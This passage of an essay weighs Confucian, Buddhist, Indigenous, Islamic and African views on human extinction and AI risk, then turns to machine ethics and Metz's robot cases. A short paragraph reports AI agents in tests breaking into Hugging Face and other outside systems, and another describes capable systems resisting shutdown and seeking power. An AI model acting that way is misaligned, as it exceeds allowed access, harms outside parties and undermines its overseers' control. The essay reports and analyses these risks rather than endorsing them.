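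The loss would still be very different from the one Bostrom describes, because a family line needs an heir but would gain little from a second trillion descendants.

Some Confucians doubt that lineage and gratitude can support duties to the distant future. Marion Hourdequin and David Wong argue that we repay the people who shaped our characters by being a good influence on those who come later. Hu, in *Moral Motivation for Future Generations, Naturally*, objects that this chain can break, because a community may die out or its descendants may reject everything it stood for. Han Feizi, an ancient rival of the Confucians, thought the descendants would be right to do so. He argued that old teachings can stop being useful, as when a sage taught people to build nests in trees to escape wild animals, which it would be foolish to live in now.

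Hu finds ideas about lineage too weak to extend concern to the distant future, and relies instead on the alarm people feel in Mencius's story of the child about to fall into a well. Hu thinks people can also feel this alarm for strangers who will live long after their own culture has gone. That is a good reason to spare future people harm, but not a reason to ensure that there are future people, because the alarm is a response to someone in danger. An argument that extinction is also bad because it prevents future people from existing would have to rest on those ideas about lineage instead.

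### Worlds that end and begin again

Buddhists have been thinking about the end of the world for more than two thousand years. In one early discourse, the Buddha describes how seven suns will appear in turn and burn the earth until not even ash remains. He wants his monks to stop clinging to things that cannot last. In another discourse, people become so wicked that their lifespan falls to ten years. For seven days they hunt each other like animals, while a few hide in forests and caves. When the survivors come out, they embrace one another and resolve to stop killing, and human lifespans slowly lengthen again until the next Buddha, Metteyya, is born.

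In this picture, worlds form and perish over immense periods, and beings who die in one are reborn in another. Human extinction would therefore not have the finality that makes it so important to longtermists. It could still be a serious loss, because a human life is rare and offers the best opportunity to reach liberation. The Buddha compared the chance of a human birth to that of a blind turtle, surfacing once a century, putting its head through a yoke adrift on the ocean. If no humans were left in this world, many beings might have to wait much longer for that opportunity. No Buddhist text discussed here draws this conclusion about extinction, but it follows fairly easily.

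The problem is harder for the many modern Buddhists who doubt or reject rebirth. If suffering is all that matters, the painless disappearance of every sentient being might look like success, because an empty planet has no suffering. Buddhists have good replies to this. In his first sermon, the Buddha listed the craving for non-existence among the causes of suffering. Śāntideva wished all beings immeasurable life and vowed to remain for as long as space and the world endure to relieve their suffering, which he would hardly have done if he thought non-existence was the goal.

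The replies show that Buddhists need not welcome extinction, but the replies give no reason to keep having children. Buddhist monks and nuns are celibate, and the bodhisattva vows to save existing beings, not to create more. So Buddhists who don't believe in rebirth probably have little to say against extinction if it happens because people stop having children. If it happens because everyone is killed, they would object as strongly as anyone, and on behalf of animals too.

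They can also work for people in the distant future. In the early seventh century, the Chinese monk Jingwan expected Buddhism to decline and began carving its scriptures on stone, to be sealed in caves near Beijing for readers who might need them. The project took centuries and made sense only if he thought someone would be there to read the scriptures.

### Peoples who have already lost a world

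The Onondaga leader Oren Lyons wrote that Haudenosaunee chiefs must make every decision with the seventh generation in mind. At about thirty years per generation, that is roughly two centuries, much longer than most governments plan for but very short by Bostrom's standards.

Some Indigenous thinkers also want humans to continue for the sake of the land. In *Braiding Sweetgrass*, Kimmerer describes a student's experiment in which sweetgrass grew back well where people harvested it with care and declined where they left it alone. The experiment covers only one plant, and many species would do much better without us, but it is a useful answer to environmentalists who think the earth would be better off if humanity disappeared. If people are relatives of other living things and have something to give them, as Kimmerer believes, human extinction would be a loss to those that remained.

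In a 2018 article on Indigenous views of the climate crisis, Whyte questions what people mean by the end of the world and writes that many Indigenous people already live in what their ancestors would have considered a dystopia. Settlers took their land, and the plants, animals and languages they had organised their lives around became scarce or vanished. A people can end this way even if it has many living descendants.

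This has the form of a further-loss view, applied to a people instead of a species. On this view, the disappearance of a nation is worse than the sum of the deaths, and may be a loss even if no one dies. Whyte does not use Torres's terms, but someone who thinks this way has reason to object to using "existential" only for dangers to humanity as a whole, since a small people could lose its future in a disaster that would barely change Bostrom's sum.

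### Planting at the end of the world

Muslims believe that the world will end at an hour known only to God. In a well-known saying attributed to Muhammad, someone holding a palm shoot when that hour arrives is told to plant it if he can. This suggests that the belief need not make Muslims fatalistic about extinction.

Early Muslims also considered later generations when they decided how to divide property. After the conquest of Iraq in the seventh century, soldiers expected the caliph ʿUmar to share out the farmland among them. He refused and taxed the land instead, because dividing it would have left nothing for those who came after.

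Al-Ghazālī thought God's law exists to protect five necessities, including lineage, and al-Shāṭibī remarked that without offspring humanity would not ordinarily continue. It is reasonable to infer that both men would have condemned extinction through childlessness, even if everyone agreed to it, because it would destroy one of the five necessities. They would not have judged an end brought about by God in the same way, because the wrong is for humans to end a trusteeship that was not theirs to end.

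### Why some Chinese philosophers are less alarmed

Bing Song directs the China Center of the Berggruen Institute, a research organisation, and has edited a book of Chinese philosophers' writings on AI. Song, in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, reports that there has been much less panic about existential risk in China than in the West. She gives three reasons:

- **Humans are not supreme.** Confucians, Daoists and Buddhists all see people as part of nature, not above it. People have always lived alongside beings that surpass them in some ways, and to a Daoist, whose tradition is full of immortals, an AI system might be one more.
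- **Change is normal.** In the *Book of Changes*, reality is constant change, and any situation contains the seed of a new one. Buddhists likewise hold that nothing lasts.
- **Reform starts with oneself.** All three traditions emphasise self-cultivation. Many Chinese philosophers therefore think that humans may be the real problem, and that people who are not ethically responsible cannot build machines that are.

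Daoist texts support her first two reasons. When Zhuangzi's wife died, a friend found him drumming on a pot and singing. Zhuangzi said he had grieved at first, but then saw that her life and death had followed one another like the seasons. Someone who felt this way about the whole species would see no further loss in its end. But an extinction caused by AI would not be part of a natural cycle, and Song says respect for natural ways of life gives people grounds to guide AI and sometimes to suppress it.

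These reasons are less reassuring than they first appear. People can accept that everyone dies and still try to prevent deaths, as doctors do. Treating humans as equal to other creatures doesn't make eight billion human deaths any less terrible, and a disaster that killed everyone would probably kill many animals too. The appeal to self-cultivation is advice about how to prevent extinction, not a claim about how bad it would be.

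Song also mentions that many Chinese philosophers don't believe machines will become more intelligent than people. This is a prediction rather than a moral view, and recent progress in AI has made it much harder to defend, so anyone who was calm for this reason should now be less calm.

Her account is an informed impression rather than a survey. She also reports that many Chinese philosophers fear people will lose their autonomy, and that Confucians are the most alarmed because robots that care for the old could take over family duties. She describes the views of scholars, not of the Chinese state, whose official publications have since carried their own warnings.

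### Losing relationships without losing lives

The Confucian worry about care robots is about something people could lose even if no one died. In *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?*, Samuel Segun, a researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance in Cape Town, makes a similar argument from African ethics. He holds that the way companies now use AI endangers two values, relationality and human dignity.

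Segun blames the profit motive. Companies build systems to cut costs or keep people's attention, and they leave out values that don't serve those ends. Recommendation systems encourage users to focus on themselves, and they spread Western individualism among young Africans. Hiring software reduces applicants to keywords. During protests against the Nigerian police in October 2020, Facebook's automated filters marked pictures of police abuse as false and deleted them. The company had built the filters to deal with disinformation after the 2016 American election. Segun thinks facial recognition threatens dignity because it treats people as sets of measurements, and a false match can put someone in jail, away from family and friends.

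The examples vary in quality. Segun cites a finding that young adults who use social media are three times as likely to be depressed, but lonely people may also spend more time online. The deleted pictures involve a clear wrong, though a Kantian or a utilitarian would object just as much.

Segun writes about present harms and does not mention extinction, but the argument bears on existential risk, which covers more than extinction. If people have dignity because of their capacity to commune with one another, then a technology that permanently destroyed that capacity would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody. Segun doesn't claim this, and people could still reverse the harms the paper describes.

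The same values affect whether machines could be our heirs. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to include descendants with comparable moral status, even if they are not biological, so on their definition humanity might survive the death of every biological human. Segun allows that a care robot, conscious or not, could join the moral community as an object of people's solidarity, but after extinction there would be no people to show it solidarity. A Confucian who thinks in terms of bloodlines would find it even harder to accept a machine as a descendant, although Song reports that some Confucian and Daoist scholars are willing to consider AI systems companions or friends.

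### Who counts in the sum

Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. Option A will certainly save a million living people. Option B will cut the risk of human extinction by one in a million. A longtermist would compare them by multiplying the cut in risk by the number of lives that extinction would end or prevent. The table also shows the result if Option B cuts the risk by one in 10,000.

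| Whose lives count | Value of B if it cuts the risk by one in a million | Value of B if it cuts the risk by one in 10,000 | Cut at which B equals A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 8 billion people alive now | 8,000 lives | 800,000 lives | 1 in 8,000 |
| 40 billion people, living and in the next few generations | 40,000 lives | 4 million lives | 1 in 40,000 |
| 10 trillion future people | 10 million lives | 1 billion lives | 1 in 10 million |

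With the smaller cut in risk, the choice depends on whose lives count. Option B is worth ten times as much as Option A to someone who counts 10 trillion lives, but only a twenty-fifth as much to someone who counts 40 billion. With the larger cut, Option B is worth more under either total. A government can therefore justify spending on preventing extinction without counting trillions of future people, provided the danger is serious and the programme works. Whether a programme can cut the risk by one in 10,000 is an empirical question for engineers and forecasters.

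The middle row includes the loss of future people as well as the deaths of people now alive, so it may not be a compromise that everybody could accept. If humanity died out tomorrow, 32 billion of those 40 billion people would never be born. Someone who follows Lyons in thinking about the seventh generation might count them, but a strict equivalence theorist would use the top row, where A comes out slightly ahead even with the larger cut in risk.

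Many of the thinkers in this section would refuse to do this calculation. When King Hui of Liang asked Mencius how he could profit his kingdom, Mencius asked why the king had to speak of profit when there was humaneness and justice. Metz denies that the right act is the one that produces the most good. Nyamudo sends help to the storm's victims without counting how many future people the gold might have served. The example therefore tests only one part of their ethics, their view of who counts. A Confucian might care deeply that humanity continues and still think that a ruler who let a million subjects die for a one-in-a-million chance had neglected a ruler's duties.

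## Should existential risk come before harms already happening?

The Confucian ruler had to weigh a million certain deaths against a tiny chance of extinction. In real debates about AI, people disagree about how small that chance is and whether preparing for a catastrophe takes anything away from people whom AI systems already harm. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how people assess risk in public, quotes a 2023 Nature editorial that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." Some critics go further and say that many people in the Global South (loosely, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) already face threats to their existence.

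### Threats in the present

Singh and Vale, in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, an entry in the AI Now Institute's lexicon of AI terms, argue as follows:

1. How dangerous a threat is depends on how exposed and vulnerable people are, as well as on the threat itself.
2. AI already exposes people in the Global South to military, economic and environmental threats, and colonial rule has left many of their societies with weak defences.
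3. These threats are as large and as morally important as the ones that philosophers predict from superintelligent AI.
4. Research on superintelligence uses up limited money and attention.
5. So the threats that people in the Global South face now deserve greater concern.

Their military example comes from Libya, where a United Nations panel reported in 2021 that autonomous weapons had pursued retreating troops and supply convoys. Their economic example is call centres in countries such as the Philippines. Bots handled less than 10% of the work before the pandemic and almost 25% by early 2021. The environmental threats come from mining for AI hardware and from the electronic waste that rich countries send abroad.

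The first premise is sound, but the third is much too strong. Losing a call-centre job can ruin a family, but none of these examples threatens a whole population, let alone humanity. Singh and Vale could drop the third premise and still have a good argument, because the harms are happening now and fall on people who gain little from the technology.

Singh and Vale's argument is stronger when they use Bostrom's categories against him. His list of existential catastrophes includes "flawed realisation," in which humanity develops advanced technology but in a way that is dismal and can't be put right. Singh and Vale think this describes a future in which people escape a hostile superintelligence while ecosystems collapse and vulnerable populations live in misery, though the description fits only if the misery is permanent.

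### The hare and the fruit

*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) begins with a Buddhist tale. A ripe fruit falls on a hare resting under a palm tree, and the hare decides the earth is coming to an end. It runs, other animals join it, and a lion stops the herd before they all drown in the sea.

Jecker and colleagues believe that talk of extinction is causing a similar stampede. Their argument has four main premises:

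1. Many of those who warn of extinction have money invested in AI, or belong to a narrow group of mostly white, male and Western graduates, so they can't claim to speak for humanity.
2. Their priorities rest on utilitarian assumptions, which undervalue the relationships that many other traditions start from.
3. Nobody can calculate the odds of an AI catastrophe, and nuclear war, climate change and drug-resistant infections are plausibly at least as likely to become existential threats.
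4. AI already does documented harm. In one preliminary study, for example, GPT-4 gave different diagnoses depending on a patient's race or gender.

The first premise is a reason to check what the companies say, but it doesn't make the warnings false. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for his work on AI, left Google so he could speak openly about the same danger. The third premise supports spending more on preventing nuclear war at least as well as it supports spending less on AI safety.

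On the second premise, Jecker and colleagues turn to Ubuntu, which they read as a "family first" ethic that permits some partiality towards people alive now. But they also cite Behrens, for whom the family spans the generations, so this partiality would extend to future people. Even partiality towards the living gives a reason to prevent extinction.

They conclude, more mildly than the tale suggests, that we need a "wide-angle lens" that takes existential risk seriously alongside other concerns. They recommend building international solidarity because it would help against several dangers at once. So they accept work on preventing extinction but object to putting it first.

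They also leave out the most useful part of the Buddhist original, in which the lion asks who saw the earth breaking up, traces the rumour back to the hare, and goes with it to the tree to look. They find only a fruit on the ground, so the animals were wrong to run. Whether people are wrong to worry about AI likewise depends on what they find when they investigate the risks.

### An African argument against a pause

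Kassa (2025), in *Ancient Wisdom, African Philosophy, and Future Technology*, opposes even a short pause in AI development. Kassa, a theologian at Villanova University in Pennsylvania, draws on two African sources. In ancient Egyptian thought, *ma'at* is the order that governs the cosmos, the gods and human conduct. The other source is a cosmology behind the word Ubuntu, in which a vital force called *ntu* runs through everything that exists. Human beings are *mu-ntu*, and technology belongs to *ki-ntu*, the category of things. The argument against a pause is short:

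1. Everything that exists, including technology, belongs to one interdependent whole.
2. Stopping any part of the whole, even for a moment, upsets the balance that sustains the rest.
3. So nobody should stop the development of AI, even for a moment.

The second premise is too broad, since it would also forbid governments to ban landmines or leaded petrol. Kassa's own sources fit restraint at least as well. Kassa lists self-control and moderation among the virtues of *ma'at*, and quotes Masolo's account of *ki-ntu*, in which things act only under the command of an intelligent being. Kassa answers that AI has since become intelligent and will know, as humans do, that we all belong together. Kassa gives no evidence for this prediction about how machines will behave, and even warns that AI systems may copy the way humans exploit one another.

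A more practical objection to a pause is that it could delay benefits. Jecker and colleagues mention halicin and abaucin, two antibiotics that researchers found with the help of AI and that kill some of the most dangerous resistant bacteria. A pause could in principle apply only to the most powerful general systems and exempt such research, but Jecker and colleagues doubt that anyone could separate the two in practice.

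### Why the Global South may have most to lose

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues share many of Singh and Vale's worries but want more attention to future systems. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024), they define "highly capable AI" as systems that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people and pursue long-term goals with little supervision. In 2024 they expected such systems within five to ten years. They give six reasons why Global South countries should care about them.

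Poorer countries have long competed by offering cheap labour. If AI can do office work, and robots can later do factory work, foreign companies may move both kinds of work back home, and most of the gains will go to the countries that own the systems.

Autonomous weapons could also make war more destructive. They make it easier to start a war because they spare the attacker's own soldiers. Africa had more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in 2017, and groups that can't build these weapons could get them from foreign backers. Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates have already been accused of supplying drones and other weapons to the two sides in Sudan.

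The third reason is the risk of dictatorship. A government could use AI agents to watch its critics indefinitely, and machines are less likely than soldiers to refuse an order out of conscience. Many countries in the Global South have recently been under authoritarian rule and have courts too weak or corrupt to restrain it.

Fourth, people in countries such as Brazil, India and South Africa trust AI more than people in rich countries do, which could make them easier to manipulate. Fifth, AI companies train their systems largely on Western text and often on the judgements of Western raters. If businesses and governments everywhere adopt these systems, they will also import Western norms.

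The last reason is that developers still cannot reliably make AI systems pursue the goals they intend. A very capable system with the wrong goals might resist being shut down, seek power and eventually kill a great many people, or everyone. Abungu and colleagues consider such deaths especially unjust in countries that neither built the technology nor gained much from it. They add that extinction would go against the care for future generations found in many of these countries' traditions.

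The evidence for these reasons is uneven. The surveys on trust measure attitudes, and someone who thinks well of AI may still notice when it is deceptive. Extinction would kill everyone, so the sixth reason shows that the Global South would suffer an injustice, but not that it has more to lose. The case for "most to lose" rests on the other five reasons, which mostly describe worse versions of harms that people already suffer. Singh and Vale name two of these harms, war and lost work, and fear that attention to future risks will distract people from them. Abungu and colleagues think that without such attention, people will miss their best chance to limit them.

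The chance to act comes before the systems exist, because national rules may do little afterwards. People can get around a block with a virtual private network, and the data centres may be in another country. As of late 2024, Abungu and colleagues knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its own society.

### What a bystander can do

Poorer countries may still have little influence over companies in California. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, give four reasons to think they have more than people assume:

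1. **Computing power.** India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme by 2023, and Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data-centre capacity there. A host government can demand reports on large training runs and inspect the buildings.
2. **Human feedback.** Companies improve their models by having people compare and label the models' answers, and much of this work goes to low-paid workers in countries such as Kenya and India.
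3. **Open models.** When a company publishes a model, developers anywhere can modify it, so any country with skilled developers needs rules on testing the results.
4. **Diplomacy.** Developing countries have often changed international rules that richer countries wrote.

The fourth reason has the best evidence. During the HIV epidemic, African and other developing countries pressed the World Trade Organization to put public health before drug patents. In 2001 its members confirmed that governments could license cheap generic drugs without the patent owner's consent.

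The computing argument is weaker. India's best computer stood 75th in a world ranking, and Abungu, Malonza and Adan concede that American regulation is probably the main way to control American companies. The argument from human feedback also depends on companies continuing to need the workers who provide it, but AI systems can already do part of their job.

Poorer countries' influence could also make matters worse. At the Paris climate talks in 2015, India argued that these countries needed room to grow, and helped win them lighter duties. If their governments come to believe that highly capable AI is essential to development, they may use the same influence to get weaker safety rules. Abungu, Malonza and Adan therefore want officials to hear about the risks before that belief takes hold. They claim only that catastrophic AI is one of several important problems, not that it is obviously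 the most important. This position is very close to Jecker and colleagues' wide-angle lens.

### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

Singh and Vale's fourth premise, that one concern takes attention from the other, is a testable factual claim. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of it in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

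Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first and third experiments, participants then rated what AI could cause. In the second and third, they rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be. The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines. "Not significant" means the result could easily be due to chance once the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

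| What participants rated | First measured | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

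The only sign of distraction, a drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, did not recur. The figures for the third experiment imply a 95% range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the same effect, so a drop as large as the earlier one is unlikely, at least among Americans. Participants in every group of that experiment also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

This is good evidence that frightening headlines don't make individual readers forget about bias or lost jobs, but much weaker evidence about governments. A reader can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a ministry that hires a biosecurity expert may have no money left for an auditor. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The International AI Safety Report dropped bias and privacy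 in 2026, in the expectation that other bodies would cover them. One test for distraction is whether those bodies got the money to do so.

The participants also all lived in two rich countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that fear of doomsday and the usual focus on immediate harms both fail to describe what AI could do to the Global South. A survey in Nairobi or Manila might need a different list of harms.

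### Many small harms and one collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that present harms could themselves lead to catastrophe, in which case preventing them would compete less with reducing existential risk. In her accumulative hypothesis, many lesser harms interact over years and weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. She distinguishes this from the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster.

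She illustrates this with a story set in 2035. Forged videos have become so convincing that people no longer know what to believe. Criminals use AI to take over household devices and attack power grids with them. Governments watch everyone, so citizens censor themselves and stop trusting institutions. Trading algorithms and deceptive financial products make markets fragile. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer believe their leaders, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars that leave no government able to organise a recovery. A society with sound markets and trusted leaders might have got through the same blackout.

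Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the world is now far more connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Her reply explains how a collapse could become global but not why it would be permanent, and the world recovered from most of the pandemic's disruption. She sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative route is less likely than the decisive one, but she gives no estimate for either and calls for computer simulations. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposes, more cautiously, that existing AI could add to already identified dangers, such as nuclear war.

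The hypothesis gives governments a reason to favour work that reduces both present harms and existential risk, such as securing power grids, limiting surveillance and exposing forged videos. It gives them much less reason to address other present harms. Discrimination appears in the 2035 story but has little to do with the collapse, and a bank's refusal to lend to good borrowers is unlikely to cause one. Those borrowers are still owed fair treatment, whether or not it affects the risk of extinction.

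### Separating values from probabilities

Suppose the ministers of a country of 50 million people care only about their own living citizens, and can afford only one of two programmes. The first would save 200 lives by correcting a biased system that chooses patients for hospital care. The second would send engineers and lawyers to international talks on AI, and would cut the risk of human extinction by a thousandth of its present size.

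Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that human-level AI leads to an outcome such as extinction at 5%. At 5%, the country's expected death toll is 2.5 million, and the talks would save 2,500 lives on average. At one in 100,000, they would save an average of half a life. Ministers should choose the talks if the chance is above 0.4% and the other programme if it is below. The ministers all have the same, very partial values, so they can disagree only about the probability or about whether the talks would achieve even that much.

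Neither number is easy to estimate. Jecker and colleagues wrote in 2024 that forecasts of AI catastrophe can't draw on empirical evidence, but some evidence now exists. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the evaluation group METR found that about 700 of them had joined the attack. By September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests, and judged that the models had acted recklessly. None of these systems permanently escaped human control, so we can't use the incidents to estimate how likely extinction is, but it is no longer reasonable to dismiss loss of control as a distant worry because AI agents don't behave this way.

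Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the 5%. A minister might hold that a state must stop wronging its own citizens before it insures them against anything, and would correct the hospital system first. A longtermist would choose the talks even at a far lower probability, because of the value they place on future lives. Jecker and colleagues also make a claim about values when they say that people who never exist are not wronged. Abungu and colleagues mostly make forecasts, which events could prove wrong.

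Some present harms can be stopped without taking money from research on AI safety. The police in Delhi, for example, could stop using facial recognition on protesters.

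## Would machines built on these ethics act differently?

Machine ethics is the study of how to make automated systems act in line with moral norms. Anyone who builds a machine to act on its own has to decide beforehand what it should do. If Ubuntu or Buddhist ethics ranks harms differently from utilitarianism, a machine built on it should sometimes choose differently, and its designers should be able to say when.

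### How a theory becomes a program

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 48 such machines. Some designers work top-down, writing a theory into the program as rules. Others work bottom-up, training the program on labelled examples, and some combine the two.

A utilitarian machine lists the actions open to it and predicts the possible outcomes of each. It then chooses the action a with the highest expected total:

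U(a) = Σ p(o | a) × [u₁(o) + u₂(o) + … + uₙ(o)]

The sum runs over every possible outcome o, where p(o | a) is the outcome's probability if the machine does a, and u₁ to uₙ are the gains or losses in wellbeing of the n people affected. Everyone's wellbeing has the same weight. The difficulty is finding the numbers. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that a different measure of wellbeing can give a different answer, and that the calculation may take too long to be useful.

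A duty-based machine checks actions against rules, which can conflict. In the 2000s the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson handled such conflicts with a program that learned from cases on which medical ethicists agreed. It advised health workers whose patients refused treatment, and scored each option from −2 to +2 on three duties: doing good, avoiding harm and respecting autonomy. From a few cases it derived the general rule that a worker should challenge a refusal only if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would do some harm or give up a large benefit.

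A Kantian machine would test the rule behind an action. Borrowing money on a false promise follows a rule that defeats itself, since nobody would lend if everyone did the same. A program could add the rule to its model of how people behave and look for a contradiction. But the result depends on how the programmer words the rule. A rule that permits false promises only when the lender was born on 29 February would hardly disturb lending, so it might pass.

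Developers can now train a language model on an ethical theory instead. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 decide 680 dilemmas that had divided human judges, answering each as a utilitarian, as a duty theorist and as a virtue ethicist. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on one theory at a time. The model earned three points for a choice that matched the theory, lost one for a choice that conflicted with it, and earned up to two more for using the theory's vocabulary.

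On 50 dilemmas the model had not seen, utilitarian training raised its utilitarian score from 0.207 to 0.964, and duty-based training raised its duty score from 0.207 to 0.657. Training on virtue ethics brought no improvement, perhaps because the model already leaned towards virtue ethics. The three scores add up to one, so they measure which theory a model leans towards, not how often it applies the theory correctly. The answers treated as correct were only Claude's interpretation of each theory.

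The three theories disagreed on 171 of the 680 dilemmas. In one of these, a wounded enemy soldier will soon be fit to fight again, and only the utilitarian verdict was to kill him. All three theories agreed that a police officer should shoot an armed abuser who is about to kill his victim. If rival Western theories agree on about three-quarters of a set of hard cases, a machine built on another tradition may also differ from them in only a minority of cases.

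The experiment also shows that a machine can maximise a score without being utilitarian. Reinforcement learning always maximises a reward, but developers can reward a model for keeping promises. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) similarly trains GPT-4o on choices calculated from formulas, drawing on an economic model of a person who decides partly by asking, as Kant did, what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

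Western values dominate the design of artificial moral agents, according to a survey by Zoshak and Dew cited in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025). The methods don't require Western values. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020) includes models of egoism and of a Christian theory on which acts are right because God commands them, and engineers could presumably encode Mencius's ethics too.

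### The injured passengers

In his chapter for Okyere-Manu's collection, Metz gives four reasons from African ethics against programming machines to maximise utility. He treats machines as tools, so if one does something wrong, the people who made or released it are responsible.

Metz's first reason is human dignity. A self-driving car might be carrying two badly injured passengers who will die unless it reaches a hospital in time, which it can do only by running down a pedestrian. A car that minimised deaths would hit the pedestrian. Metz thinks this violates the pedestrian's right to life, because a person with dignity is not just one life in a total.

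Metz accepts, however, that a car that must hit either two pedestrians or one should probably hit the one. A programmer needs a rule that separates these cases, and he doesn't supply it. One possible rule is that a car may reduce the number of people it is about to kill, but may not kill anyone to rescue people from some other danger. This would separate the cases because the passengers are in danger from their injuries, not from the car.

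A utilitarian could reply that people would be terrified of such cars, so programming them this way would do more harm than good. Metz answers a similar reply about a sheriff who can stop a mob from killing two innocent people by framing and executing one, stipulating that nobody will ever find out. A sheriff who acts once might keep the secret, but a carmaker installs the same program in thousands of cars, and the public would soon find out.

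Choosing a program is therefore more like passing a law than performing a single act. This supports rule utilitarians, who follow whichever rules would do the most good if people adopted them. Metz sets them aside, though he believes many of his objections apply to them as well. He could fairly say that they protect the pedestrian for a poor reason, since they would do so only as long as killing pedestrians was bad for public confidence.

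### The weapon and the dominated people

The second reason is group rights. Metz imagines that powers outside Africa enslave a small African people and force them to mine minerals for foreign economies. A weapon that maximised utility might fight on the slaveholders' side. If slavery took 100 units of wellbeing from each of 10,000 people, and cheap minerals gave 100 million foreigners 0.02 units each, the loss would be 1 million units and the gain 2 million. Metz thinks a weapon should help the enslaved people resist, whatever the totals.

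The case is convincing mostly because it involves slavery. Every enslaved person has an individual right to be free, so a Kantian weapon would also side with them. To test group rights, we need a case in which individuals keep their rights. Suppose the foreigners rule mildly, allow free speech and share the profits, but never let the people govern themselves. Metz cites the 1981 African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which gives peoples a right to resist domination. That right would still apply here, but it is much less clear that a machine should kill to enforce it.

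Metz writes that the weapon should side with the oppressed "regardless of the numbers involved," meaning that oppression is wrong even when it benefits a majority. This does not permit killing any number of people in a just cause, which would violate the dignity that Metz's first reason protects. Someone would also have to specify who the oppressor is. In practice, the state rich enough to build the weapon would often decide, and few states think of themselves as oppressors.

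### Mother or visitor?

The third reason is that family comes first. A home robot can save either its owner's mother or a visitor, but not both. If the two rescues would do equal good, a utilitarian would toss a coin. If the mother is old and sick and the visitor is young and healthy, a utilitarian robot would probably save the visitor. Metz thinks the owner should program the robot to save the mother, at least by default.

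It is harder to say how strong the default should be. Suppose the mother could expect to live another 5 years and the visitor another 55. If the robot is equally likely to succeed with either, it should save the mother first only if each of her years counts more than 11 times as much as each of the visitor's. If it has a 20% chance of saving the mother and a 90% chance of saving the visitor, her years must count about 50 times as much. A son might accept either figure, or say that no figure is high enough. Metz gives no number, so an engineer would have to decide how much priority to program.

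The robot has no mother of its own, so its partiality has to come from somebody else. It is best understood as acting for the household, much as the son would if he were there. This argument does not extend to a robot ambulance, which acts for the public and should not rescue its manufacturer's relatives first.

Metz's other example is less persuasive. A doctor has programmed a robot to nurse a long-standing patient in hospital, and Metz thinks the robot should not neglect that patient whenever another doctor's patient has slightly greater needs. But if the robot belongs to the hospital, it acts for everyone on the ward. If it belongs to the doctor, patients whose doctors have no robots will get worse care.

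A utilitarian could also defend saving the mother. Families might refuse to buy a robot that would abandon them in a fire, and family loyalty does a great deal of good. The robot would then have the same program for a different reason, as with the car.

### Sacrificing oneself

Metz's last reason is that people may give up their own good for others even when this lowers total wellbeing. A hungry mother may give her son the only food, even though she would benefit from it more. If a vicious dog is chasing two strangers, one may lure it toward himself, even though the total harm would be smaller if it caught the other. Utilitarianism forbids both sacrifices, because one's own wellbeing counts as much as anyone else's.

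Metz concludes that people in charge of a machine should be able to tell it to save others before them. A parent could set a care robot to rescue a sickly child first, and an officer could have a weapons system count his own life for less than the lives of two other soldiers. The parent's choice seems plainly acceptable, but the officer's is more doubtful because other soldiers may depend on his survival.

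Designers can easily accommodate this objection by adding a setting, without needing a new theory of value. The danger is in how people choose the setting. An old woman who feels she is a burden might tell the robot to leave her until last, and relatives might encourage her. A relational thinker should be especially alert to this, because a choice made under family pressure is a poor example of solidarity.

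### Five answers to the robot case

Metz grants that Kantians share two of the four objections, since they believe in dignity and allow people to sacrifice their own happiness to help others. He suggests that group rights and special duties to family may still separate Kantian ethics from African ethics. Kantians mostly explain duties to particular people by promises made or benefits accepted, which leaves out some of what people owe their relatives.

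In the robot case, though, the son has accepted years of care from his mother, so a Kantian can probably agree that he should put her first. That leaves group rights as the only one of the four on which the two views clearly differ, but Metz's own example does not clearly show that difference.

| Rule | Whom should the robot save? | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Whoever's rescue would do more good, probably the young visitor | Everyone's wellbeing counts equally | Metz's account |
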